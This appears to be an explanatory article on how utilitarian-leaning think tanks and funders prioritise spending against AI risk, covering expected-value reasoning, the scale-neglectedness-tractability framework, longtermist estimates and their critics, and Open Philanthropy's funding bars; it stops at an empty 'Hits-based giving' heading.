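# How applied utilitarian think tanks prioritise interventions against AI risk

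## What applied utilitarian think tanks are and how they reason

An applied utilitarian think tank is a research body, or a funder with its own researchers, that ranks actions by their expected effect on everyone's welfare. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting each individual's welfare equally regardless of who they are or where or when they live. The think tanks apply part of this theory to decide how to spend money. They estimate what each option would lead to, weight the possible results by their probability, and favour the option that does the most good per dollar or per year of work. A few have applied this reasoning to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe.

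Many of these bodies do not call themselves utilitarian. The Global Priorities Institute existed to help people do the most good, "understood in impartial terms", which leaves open whether welfare is the only good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* puts the reduction of suffering first, but within a "commonsensical value pluralism", which takes several kinds of value seriously. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses wellbeing as a measure and adds that other things may matter too. Most of the group belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of time and money help others most. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces that movement's roots to utilitarian philosophy.

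So the label describes how these organisations work more than what they believe. Staff at all of them ask how much good another million dollars would do in one area compared with another, and they try to give a number, or at least a ranking, even when there is little evidence.

### The organisations

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. Its researchers helped develop several ideas that later groups rely on, including existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most, or among the most, in choosing what to do). By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute closed on 16 April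 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists from 2018 until it closed at the end of July 2025. Most of this work has since moved to independent nonprofits.

Rethink Priorities, which Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded in 2018, does research for donors on global health, animal welfare and AI, and builds tools for comparing these causes. Its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) put its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million and announced a new AI strategy team. An earlier AI team had become the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that writes mainly for American policymakers. The institute's *Governance* page lists Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor, the charity under which it legally operates, but in late 2025 Rethink Priorities was preparing to make the institute fully independent.

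Forethought is a small nonprofit that studies how to handle a rapid transition to a world with AI far more capable than people. Its founders are Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Their launch post, *Forethought*, set the goal of achieving a really great future as well as avoiding catastrophe. Forethought was advertising for researchers on its *Careers* page in August 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that volunteers started in 2013, works on worst-case harms from AI and published a research update in the summer of 2026.

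Two organisations come to AI risk from charity evaluation. SoGive is a small British group that analyses charities for donors, focusing directly on the good done by extra money. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, found no other impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk, although several grantmakers work in the area.

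The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. When it announced the new name, it said it had given over $4 billion, most of it from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and had supported AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It funds some of the other organisations discussed here, including the Center on Long-Term Risk. Campos and Schiff report the complaint that AI safety is close to a monoculture, with a common intellectual history and a few large donors. If so, agreement among five of these organisations is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent groups.

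### Expected value, marginal impact and counterfactual impact

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives saved, so it ranks above a project that would certainly save 80. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way, giving a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. The charity accepts that a risk-averse person would not treat the two as equal, but considers the rule a good approximation. The rule matters a lot for AI because many proposals in this field will probably achieve nothing but have a small chance of achieving a great deal.

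Two further ideas determine which outcomes go into the sum. Marginal impact is the effect of the next dollar or worker, rather than the average effect of those already committed. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it.

Suppose a course trains 50 AI safety researchers a year on a budget of $500,000, or $10,000 each. A donor offers another $100,000. Good teachers are scarce, so the course can take only five more students, at a marginal cost of $20,000 each. Three of the five would have become safety researchers anyway. The donation therefore adds two researchers to the field, at $50,000 each, which is five times the course's average cost per trainee. If there was also an even chance that another donor would have paid for the same places, the expected gain falls to one researcher, plus whatever good the other donor's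 money does elsewhere.

These adjustments are ordinary, but they depend on facts that nobody observes. For example, course organisers can count their graduates, but someone has to estimate how many of them would have entered the field without the course.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Before comparing projects, a funder usually has to choose a problem. The standard tool rates each problem on three factors: how much good solving it would do (scale, or importance), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness), and how readily extra effort makes progress (tractability, or solvability). Holden Karnofsky devised an informal version around 2013 at the project that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted that version. The essay *Against neglectedness* writes out the three ratios, which combine as follows:

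Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "% of the problem solved" between the first and second, and "% increase in resources" between the second and third. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal impact the funder wanted to know.

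A hypothetical example shows how the factors trade off. Solving problem A would add 50 million years of healthy life. The world spends $1 billion a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 10% of the problem. Problem B is smaller, at 4 million healthy years, and harder, since doubling the spending on it would solve only 5%. But the world spends only $10 million a year on B.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
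|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained by solving 1% | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in spending | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Healthy years gained from an extra $1 million | 5,000 | 20,000 |

B comes out four times better. It is 12.5 times smaller than A and half as tractable, but it is 100 times more neglected.

This advantage depends on diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar does less than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same additional share. In symbols, if F is the fraction of the problem solved and R the resources devoted to it, then F = a + k × ln(R), where a and k are constants. The effect of one more dollar is the slope of that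 curve, k/R. Ten times the resources means a tenth of the marginal effect, and this is why neglectedness can stand in for impact. If spending on B rose to $40 million a year and a doubling still solved 5%, an extra $1 million would gain 5,000 healthy years and B would only tie with A. (The table spreads the effect of a doubling evenly over it. On the logarithmic curve the first dollars of the doubling do more, so B's first extra $1 million would gain about 27,500 years.)

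In practice, the factors differ by such large multiples that 80,000 Hours converts them into scores, with every two points representing a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. For example, a problem scores 26 if solving it would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% (14 points), it receives $10 million a year and has about 100 full-time staff (8 points), and doubling the effort would solve 1% of it (4 points). One extra person would add a hundredth to the workforce, so on these figures they would reduce extinction risk by 1% × 1% × 1/100, or 0.0001%. Whether that reduction is worth a salary depends on how much value the future holds, which is itself disputed.

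80,000 Hours treats the totals with caution. It regards a gap of four points, a factor of 100, as reasonable evidence that one problem is the better choice, and a gap of three or fewer as a close call. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another. It does not believe such results, because an extreme score may be a mistake and work that looks unimportant now may prove useful in ways nobody foresaw. The definition of a problem also affects its score. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because whoever defined the narrower problem has already picked out a promising part of the broader one.

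Neglectedness is a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons, for instance because future generations cannot vote or pay. They may instead have stayed away because nothing works. Some work may also have increasing returns over part of its range. For example, a campaign for a law can achieve very little until it has enough support to pass one. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. Researchers at Founders Pledge define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, so neglectedness is one of several influences on tractability, along with political opposition and the difficulty of coordination.

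A more basic objection is that anyone who can estimate all three ratios could have estimated the cost-effectiveness directly. The best reply is that it is easier to guess what doubling the number of AI safety researchers would achieve than what an extra $1,000 would, and easier to notice when the guess is absurd. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes that the method is an equation that hardly anyone tries to solve. People usually use it to rule problems in or out. Most of the think tanks made that decision about AI risk years ago, and now face the harder choice of what to do about it.

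### The options, and why trials cannot settle the choice

The proposals for reducing AI risk fall into six broad kinds:

- Technical safety research: finding out how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to detect when they do not.
- Governance and policy: designing laws, company rules, audits and international agreements. The work on the home page of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, includes plans for enforcing American export controls on advanced chips.
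- Public advocacy: persuading voters, journalists and politicians that the risk deserves action.
- Field-building: increasing the number or skill of people who work on the problem, through courses, fellowships and help for new organisations. Rethink Priorities gave administrative and strategic support to nine early-stage projects in 2025, most of their names familiar in AI safety.
- Security: protecting AI models, chips and the systems around them from theft, sabotage and attack.
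- Preparation for life after advanced AI: working out in advance how to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, how to treat AI systems that might have experiences of their own, and how to reach a good future as well as a survivable one. These are central subjects in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*

The kinds of intervention overlap, and they compete for the same people and money. Some also take many more steps than others to have an effect. A security team may fix a vulnerability in a month. A course trains a researcher, who after some years may develop a technique. A company may or may not adopt that technique, and it may make no difference even if adopted.

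In global health, a funder can often settle this sort of question with a trial. For example, researchers give a malaria vaccine to some randomly chosen children but not to others, and count the malaria cases in each group. Open Philanthropy helped pay for late-stage trials of this kind for the R21 malaria vaccine. Such trials need many similar people or groups to compare, an outcome that happens often enough to count, and results that arrive in time to guide the next decision.

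AI catastrophe offers none of the three. There is only one world, so there can be no control group. The catastrophe has not happened, and if it did, there might be nobody left to learn from it. Campos and Schiff argue that some of the harms the whole sector exists to prevent may appear only in the future, so its members get little useful feedback on which strategies work. 80,000 Hours adds two difficulties that would remain even for milder risks. Political circumstances shift constantly, so past campaigns are a poor guide to future ones, and nobody knows beforehand how long a discovery will take.

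Trials can still test individual steps in a causal chain, such as whether a message changes people's minds or whether a course improves its students' skills. They cannot show how much changed minds or better researchers lower the probability of disaster. Coefficient Giving therefore finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less informative for catastrophic risks than for health. For catastrophic risks, it relies more on intermediate goals (aims more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project), qualitative comparison, and ranking the available grants against one another. Other groups survey experts, commission reviews or build explicit models. All of these methods depend on judgement where trial evidence is missing, and 80,000 Hours warns that different assumptions can greatly change the recommendations drawn from cost-effectiveness estimates.

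## The Global Priorities Institute: how much a small cut in AI risk is worth

A donor who could save a life with malaria nets needs a reason to pay for AI safety instead. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill offered one in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute. They argue that in the most important choices people face today, the best options are those that do the most for the far future, meaning everything more than about 100 years from now.

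Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as a benchmark. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then look for at least one way of spending money that has far larger expected benefits in the far future. They start by assuming that value is total welfare, that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and that expected value is the right guide to choice. They later relax some of these assumptions, but the second is close to essential, because the argument would fail if welfare counted even modestly less for each year it lay in the future.

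### From $1 billion to a trillion lives

The effects of most actions fade, or become impossible to predict, long before a century has passed, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some changes last. Extinction is permanent, and a world controlled by an AI system far more capable than people might also be very hard to change, because the system could copy itself indefinitely and would not age. If the world may soon enter a lasting state of this kind, and spending today changes the odds that the state is good or bad, the effect of that spending lasts as long as the state does.

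The value of a small cut in AI risk depends on how many lives the future holds. Greaves and MacAskill estimate this by multiplying how long civilisation lasts by the number of lives per century. If people stay on Earth for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, at 10 billion lives a century, there are 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) lives to come. Settling the Solar System raises the figure to 10²⁷, and filling the Milky Way with conscious digital minds raises it to 10⁴⁵. The largest scenarios dominate the average even when they are improbable. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill therefore regard their main estimate of 10²⁴ as cautious, but they also run the argument on two much smaller numbers so that it does not depend entirely on speculation about space.

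They say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much spending reduces AI risk. Experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, but they assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. This is equivalent to $10 billion per basis point, the unit in which some funders set their thresholds. Since $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, it buys a reduction of one in a trillion. Multiplying that by the number of future lives gives the expected number of lives saved by $100.

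| Estimate | Expected future lives | An assumption that yields it | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | A one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the Solar System | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | A million years on Earth and no larger scenario | 100 |
| Bednets, for comparison | | $4,000 per life | 0.025 |

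Even on the restricted estimate, reducing AI risk saves 4,000 times as many lives per $100 as bednets do. On the same estimate, searching for the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives per $100 and strengthening health systems to prevent extinction-level pandemics saves 0.02, both fewer than bednets. So if the future is confined to Earth, the conclusion rests on the AI example, the only one whose inputs are guesses.

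Greaves and MacAskill give a set of inputs on which the argument fails. If there are 10¹⁴ lives to come, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves only 0.001 lives. They consider this combination unreasonable, but accept that the matter is contentious. The survey figures give some support to a risk above 0.001%. Nothing comparable supports the claim that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and the result depends just as much on that figure. The 1% figure also applies to 2021, when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. If returns diminish, the next $1 billion reduces the risk by less now.

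They give another reason to focus on AI. Some people think that extinction is bad for those who die but that the absence of later generations harms nobody. On that view, preventing extinction loses most of its far-future value. But after an AI takeover, a huge population, perhaps of digital minds, might live well or badly for a very long time. Improving their lives matters on a wider range of moral views than preventing extinction does.

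### Risk in every later century

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who has also worked at the Global Priorities Institute, accepts the utilitarian assumptions and disputes the arithmetic. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, and humanity faces the same probability of extinction, r, in each one. The expected number of centuries to come is the sum of the chances of surviving each of them:

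(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% in every century, which is close to several well-known estimates for this century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

At 10 billion lives a century, the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives requires 10,000 centuries. Setting (1 − r)/r in the formula equal to 10,000 gives r = 1/10,001, or a risk of about 0.01% a century. The risk would have to stay at that level, 2,000 times lower than 20%, in every century. At a risk of 1% a century, the chance of surviving all 10,000 centuries is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

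Thorstad's model also implies, surprisingly, that the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Surviving the present century is worth 1/r centuries in expectation, namely this one plus the (1 − r)/r that follow. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later risks. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is f × r × 1/r = f centuries. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are therefore each worth half a century of human life. When the risk is higher, the action is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but humanity can also expect to survive for less time afterwards.

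Future centuries might be better or more populous than this one, so Thorstad considers a case where a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today. This growth makes reducing risk astronomically valuable only when risk is already low. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, and 49,950 times if it is 0.2%.

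*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023; later version in *Ethics*, 2024) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. One estimate is for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Under one of its three models of that risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk each century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost reaches $35,000 to $100,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at around $100 per year of life saved.

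He also objects to treating the number of people a planet could support as a forecast of how many will live there. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and are heading the same way elsewhere. If they settle at about 1.66 children per woman, demographers' models imply that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even if no catastrophe ever occurs.

Putting these smaller futures into Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, with their 0.001-point reduction per $1 billion unchanged, gives the following.

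| What follows if humanity survives this century | Expected lives | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion lives a century, 0.01% risk in each | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| 10 billion lives a century, 1% risk in each | 10¹² | 1 |
| 10 billion lives a century, 20% risk in each | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.05 |
| Birth rates stay low, no later catastrophe | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| Bednets, for comparison | | 0.025 |

The estimates are no longer in the trillions, but the last two futures still leave AI safety slightly ahead of bednets. With inputs this rough, that amounts to a tie. Someone who believes in a 20% risk would probably also think that AI accounts for more than 0.1 percentage points of it. If AI accounts for 10 points, and $1 billion still removes 1% of that, then $100 saves 5 lives, 200 times as many as bednets. The disagreement therefore depends on how much risk $1 billion removes, which Thorstad's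 models do not address.

Thorstad's corrections also apply only partly to two scenarios. In the first, people settle the Solar System, and he still finds 4 × 10¹⁹ expected lives at a risk of 20% per century. But he generously assumes that the population is spread evenly over time, as though the settlements were already full. At that risk, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting even 20 more centuries to build them. The second scenario involves digital minds, which can be copied, so forecasts of human birth rates are of little use in predicting their numbers. Thorstad accepts that large digital populations may be more likely than large human ones.

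### The time of perils

All this assumes that risk stays the same. According to the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now because people have acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, but it will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The idea is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

If the hypothesis is true, most of the original estimate still stands. Suppose extinction risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century thereafter. Humanity then has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving the dangerous period, after which it can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. The future is therefore worth about 6,400 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. An action that prevents extinction now protects nearly all of that value.

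However, the hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of thousands and stay low, which Thorstad considers "not well supported". Part of the difficulty, he writes elsewhere, is that each generation would have to make sacrifices to keep risk low, mainly for the benefit of others, and could not make its successors do the same. A few careless generations could therefore undo the efforts of all the others.

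Advanced AI might change this, because a system that never aged and could monitor a whole society could enforce a policy for as long as civilisation lasted. Greaves and MacAskill describe that power mainly as a danger, since it could preserve a dictator's aims just as well. But it could also keep risk low without every generation having to choose restraint.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a Rethink Priorities report by Arvo Muñoz Morán, extends Thorstad's model so that users can vary how risk changes over time, how fast value grows and how long an intervention keeps working. The model counts in years instead of centuries, so it can represent short-lived interventions, such as a law that the next government repeals. In one example, the annual extinction risk is 0.2229% for 100 years, a one-in-five chance of extinction over the century, and then drops to 0.01% until the universe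 ends after 10,000 years. An intervention halves the risk for the first five years.

If each year of civilisation has the same value, the intervention in that example adds about 29 expected years. It adds about 13 if the dangerous period lasts 500 years instead of 100, and about two and a half if the danger never ends. The value of the same five years of work varies by more than a factor of ten, depending on what happens long after the work has stopped. Removing the 10,000-year limit would widen the gap.

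A supporter of Greaves and MacAskill does not need to be confident that the dangerous period will end. A 1% chance of a future with 10¹⁴ lives still contributes 10¹² expected lives, enough on their figures for $100 to save one life, which is 40 times as good as bednets. This is a reasonable reply to Thorstad, but the conclusion then depends on an outcome that the supporter thinks is improbable.

### Fanaticism

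Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough benefit to a large guaranteed one. Maximising expected value is such a rule. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 lives for sure and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 will die. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill name this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

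Their main defence is that the alternatives are worse, and it relies on an argument by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The argument starts with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 99.9% chance of saving a million. Most people would take the gamble. The next option is a 99.8% chance of saving a billion, and the series continues, with each step lowering the probability very slightly and raising the benefit enormously. If each option is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last option is better than the first, even though it has only a minute chance of success.

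To avoid that conclusion, someone must say at some step that no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a very slightly lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas call such views timid. They show that these views lead to extreme risk aversion in some cases, and can make a choice depend on what is happening in places it cannot affect. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great.

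They also argue that the probabilities are not small enough to make acting on them fanatical. Cycling 35 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. The $1 billion in their example has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. This defence works better for a government than for an individual, since a $10,000 gift at the same rate changes the odds by one in ten billion.

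The comparison with wearing a helmet also covers only half of the gamble, because the spending has to avert a catastrophe and the vast future then has to arrive. If the low estimate rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, the probability of both is one in 100 trillion, which is too small for the comparison to be a useful guide. The objection has much less force against the restricted estimate, or if the time of perils is moderately likely to end. Later work at Rethink Priorities lets users choose their attitude to such gambles. A separate worry, known as cluelessness, is that nobody can tell whether the long-run effects of an action are good or bad on balance.

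### Counting only people alive today

A simpler response is to leave out the far future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, argue that longtermists should ask governments only for a catastrophe policy guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters could kill billions of people now living, and governments already put a price on much smaller risks of death. Shulman and Thornley think that voters could accept such a policy and that it would reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on strong longtermism.

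The economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this kind of analysis to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 10 to 20 years, people might reasonably pay 5% to 10% of their income each year to remove it, before adjusting for how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

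His formal model weighs lost consumption against the chance of surviving to enjoy later years. In the main case, the risk is 1% if nobody does anything, and it arrives once, after ten years. Spending can never remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that removable half, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on. In symbols:

Risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ), where n is the number of years' GDP spent

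Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. When he changes one input at a time, the best amount ranges from 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if future people together count as much as today's population. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

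The main result does not fit well with the simple arithmetic before it. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones seems to credit ten years of spending with lowering the risk but to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If all ten years were counted, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety in the main case, and the best amount to spend would be zero. His percentages are therefore weak support for spending on that scale.

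They are not needed for a smaller programme, because his assumption about effectiveness is so pessimistic. On that assumption, with American GDP at about $29 trillion, removing 1% of the risk would cost about $840 billion. Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion could do it. If they are right, and AI risk is only 0.1%, spending the $1 billion would save 3,400 of 340 million Americans in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $34 billion, so a government that applied its usual rules would fund the programme.

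AI safety faces a harder test when a donor compares it with other charities. The same $1 billion saves an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, or one for every $12,500, while bednets save a life for $4,000. The online discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* puts the break-even point at $234 billion per percentage point of existential risk removed. Below that cost, the spending saves present lives more cheaply than the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious inputs imply a cost of $1 trillion per point. If AI risk is 1%, the bottom of the expert range they cite, the cost falls to $100 billion, and AI safety beats those charities even without counting future generations.

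In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, say they take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking them this way. They argue that once someone multiplies even a 1% probability by a near-infinite number of future people, no harm to people today can outweigh the result. Large hypothetical numbers then draw attention and money away from damage that is already happening, such as discrimination by algorithms or poor conditions for the workers who train AI. Much of that damage is hard to quantify, so it counts for less in the calculation regardless of how much it matters.

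The present-lives argument answers the part of the objection that concerns infinite generations. A 1% chance of death within 20 years is a large risk by ordinary public safety standards, so even people who don't care about the far future have reason to pay to reduce it. But the argument does not answer the complaint about false precision. Loi and colleagues point out that probabilities of AI catastrophe are experts' personal judgements, not frequencies observed in repeated trials. This applies to Jones's 1% as much as to Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%. The argument also doesn't account for rights and dignity, which a $10 million value of life leaves out as well.

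They add that the choice of what to model may itself be biased. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy, leave countries unable to cooperate, and so make an existential threat harder to handle. They think this route to disaster is about as plausible as one caused by an AI system with the wrong goals, but it has more steps and is harder to put into a formula. They acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show how common or serious the bias is. If they are right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and a funder who counts only its immediate benefits undervalues it.

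## Coefficient Giving: funding when experts disagree about which goals help

Funders who accept that AI risk deserves money still have to decide what to fund. Coefficient Giving made most of these decisions under its old name, Open Philanthropy. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its grants on AI governance (the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how people build and use AI), explained why he could not spend as quickly as he wanted. The programme was about six years old and had always struggled to find grants that did enough good per dollar.

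### Three bottlenecks

One bottleneck was a shortage of longtermists to work on AI governance. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world would describe themselves as primarily longtermist. There were about 6,500 active effective altruists, and 40% of those who answered a survey put the long-term future first. Far fewer had the skills or interest to work on AI governance. Most of the programme's grants therefore went to people who did not share its longtermist outlook and might never have heard of that outlook.

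This mattered more because the funder did not know what it wanted those people to do. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with experienced colleagues, and they agreed on very little. They disagreed about which goals were net positive (better to achieve than not) and about whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. Agreement might even have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

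Research might have settled some of these questions, but it was hard to define projects that people outside the longtermist circle could usefully do. Researchers' approaches depend on which outcomes they care about, and a few topics were too sensitive to assign widely. These problems made each other worse. Outsiders could have worked through an agreed list of goals, but drawing up the list required longtermist researchers, and there were hardly any. The funder later commissioned a survey that asked experts to rate a long list of goals.

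### Goals that might do harm

Muehlhauser points out in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might increase catastrophic risk instead of reducing it, by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth and less hostile politics, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards. In cases like these, a funder does not know whether success would be good or bad, which grantmakers call sign uncertainty.

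A footnote to the Open Philanthropy post shows how much it matters, using two imaginary grants of $1 million each.

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of +100 units of benefit | Chance of −100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that cannot do harm | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that might do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

The grant that might do harm is twice as likely to help as to hurt, but the possible harm halves its expected value. A funder that requires at least one unit of benefit per $30,000 would reject it.

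The same calculation may explain why research often comes first. If a study could reveal in advance whether the riskier project would do harm, the funder could cancel it in the one case out of five where it would. The expected benefit would return to 40 units, double what it was without the study. Real studies are much less conclusive. Muehlhauser warned that several people, including himself, had tried for years to work out which goals were good, and that it was unclear whether they had made much progress.

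The programme funded research of this kind, for example at GovAI, an AI governance group that was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. It also supported the few goals Muehlhauser had come to think were worth pursuing, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are safe and secure. Other grants paid for scholarships and careers advice, or for training and advice for officials, such as the AI seminars that the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran for congressional staff.

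Many of these grants supported people who might matter later. Muehlhauser expected an "AI crunch time", a period in which governments and a few companies would make the most important decisions. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He advised longtermists to spend the time before then gaining skills and credibility, so that they would be in useful positions once it was clearer what to do.

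This approach postpones the choice of goals but still risks harm, because the people a funder trains may go on to speed up dangerous work. Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, which provides services to the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the programme had done more good than harm. Lightcone worried that it had helped to accelerate AI.

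### The funding bar and the last dollar

A funding bar is the lowest expected benefit per dollar that a funder accepts. To set its bar for global health, Open Philanthropy started with the value of giving a dollar to someone on an ordinary American income. It assumed that an extra dollar does proportionally more good for poorer people, so giving cash to people with a hundredth of that income is about 100 times as good. This is the origin of the "100x bar". By 2021, Muehlhauser put the bar at roughly 1,000x.

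Open Philanthropy had a separate bar for longtermist grants, which it had not settled. These grants had no obvious equivalent of a cash transfer to be measured against. Open Philanthropy had decided to divide its capital into buckets that reflected different moral outlooks, a practice it calls worldview diversification, and to apply a separate standard to each.

The underlying idea is the "last dollar". If a funder ranked every grant it could make, now or in future, by good done per dollar and funded them in order until its money ran out, the last dollar would go to the weakest grant it funded. A grant today is worth making only if it does more good per dollar than that last dollar would. Otherwise, the funder should save the money. Coefficient Giving's "very tentative, unstable guess" in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later (2016 Update)* (2016) was that the last dollar would do more good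 than a donation to GiveWell's top charities that year, though it had held a different view a year earlier.

How good a grant must be to get funded depends partly on how much money the funder has. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another large source of money for these causes, collapsed in November 2022. The share price of Meta, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, had also fallen. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it set a higher bar. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, it ranked nearly all the grants it had made over the previous 18 months and worked out how much it could spend each year if the money had to last for 20 to 50 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that between 40% and 70% of that grantmaking would have met the new standard, with 55% as a reasonable single estimate. The rest fell short because the funder had less money to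 spend, not because it considered those grants bad.

### Hits-based giving

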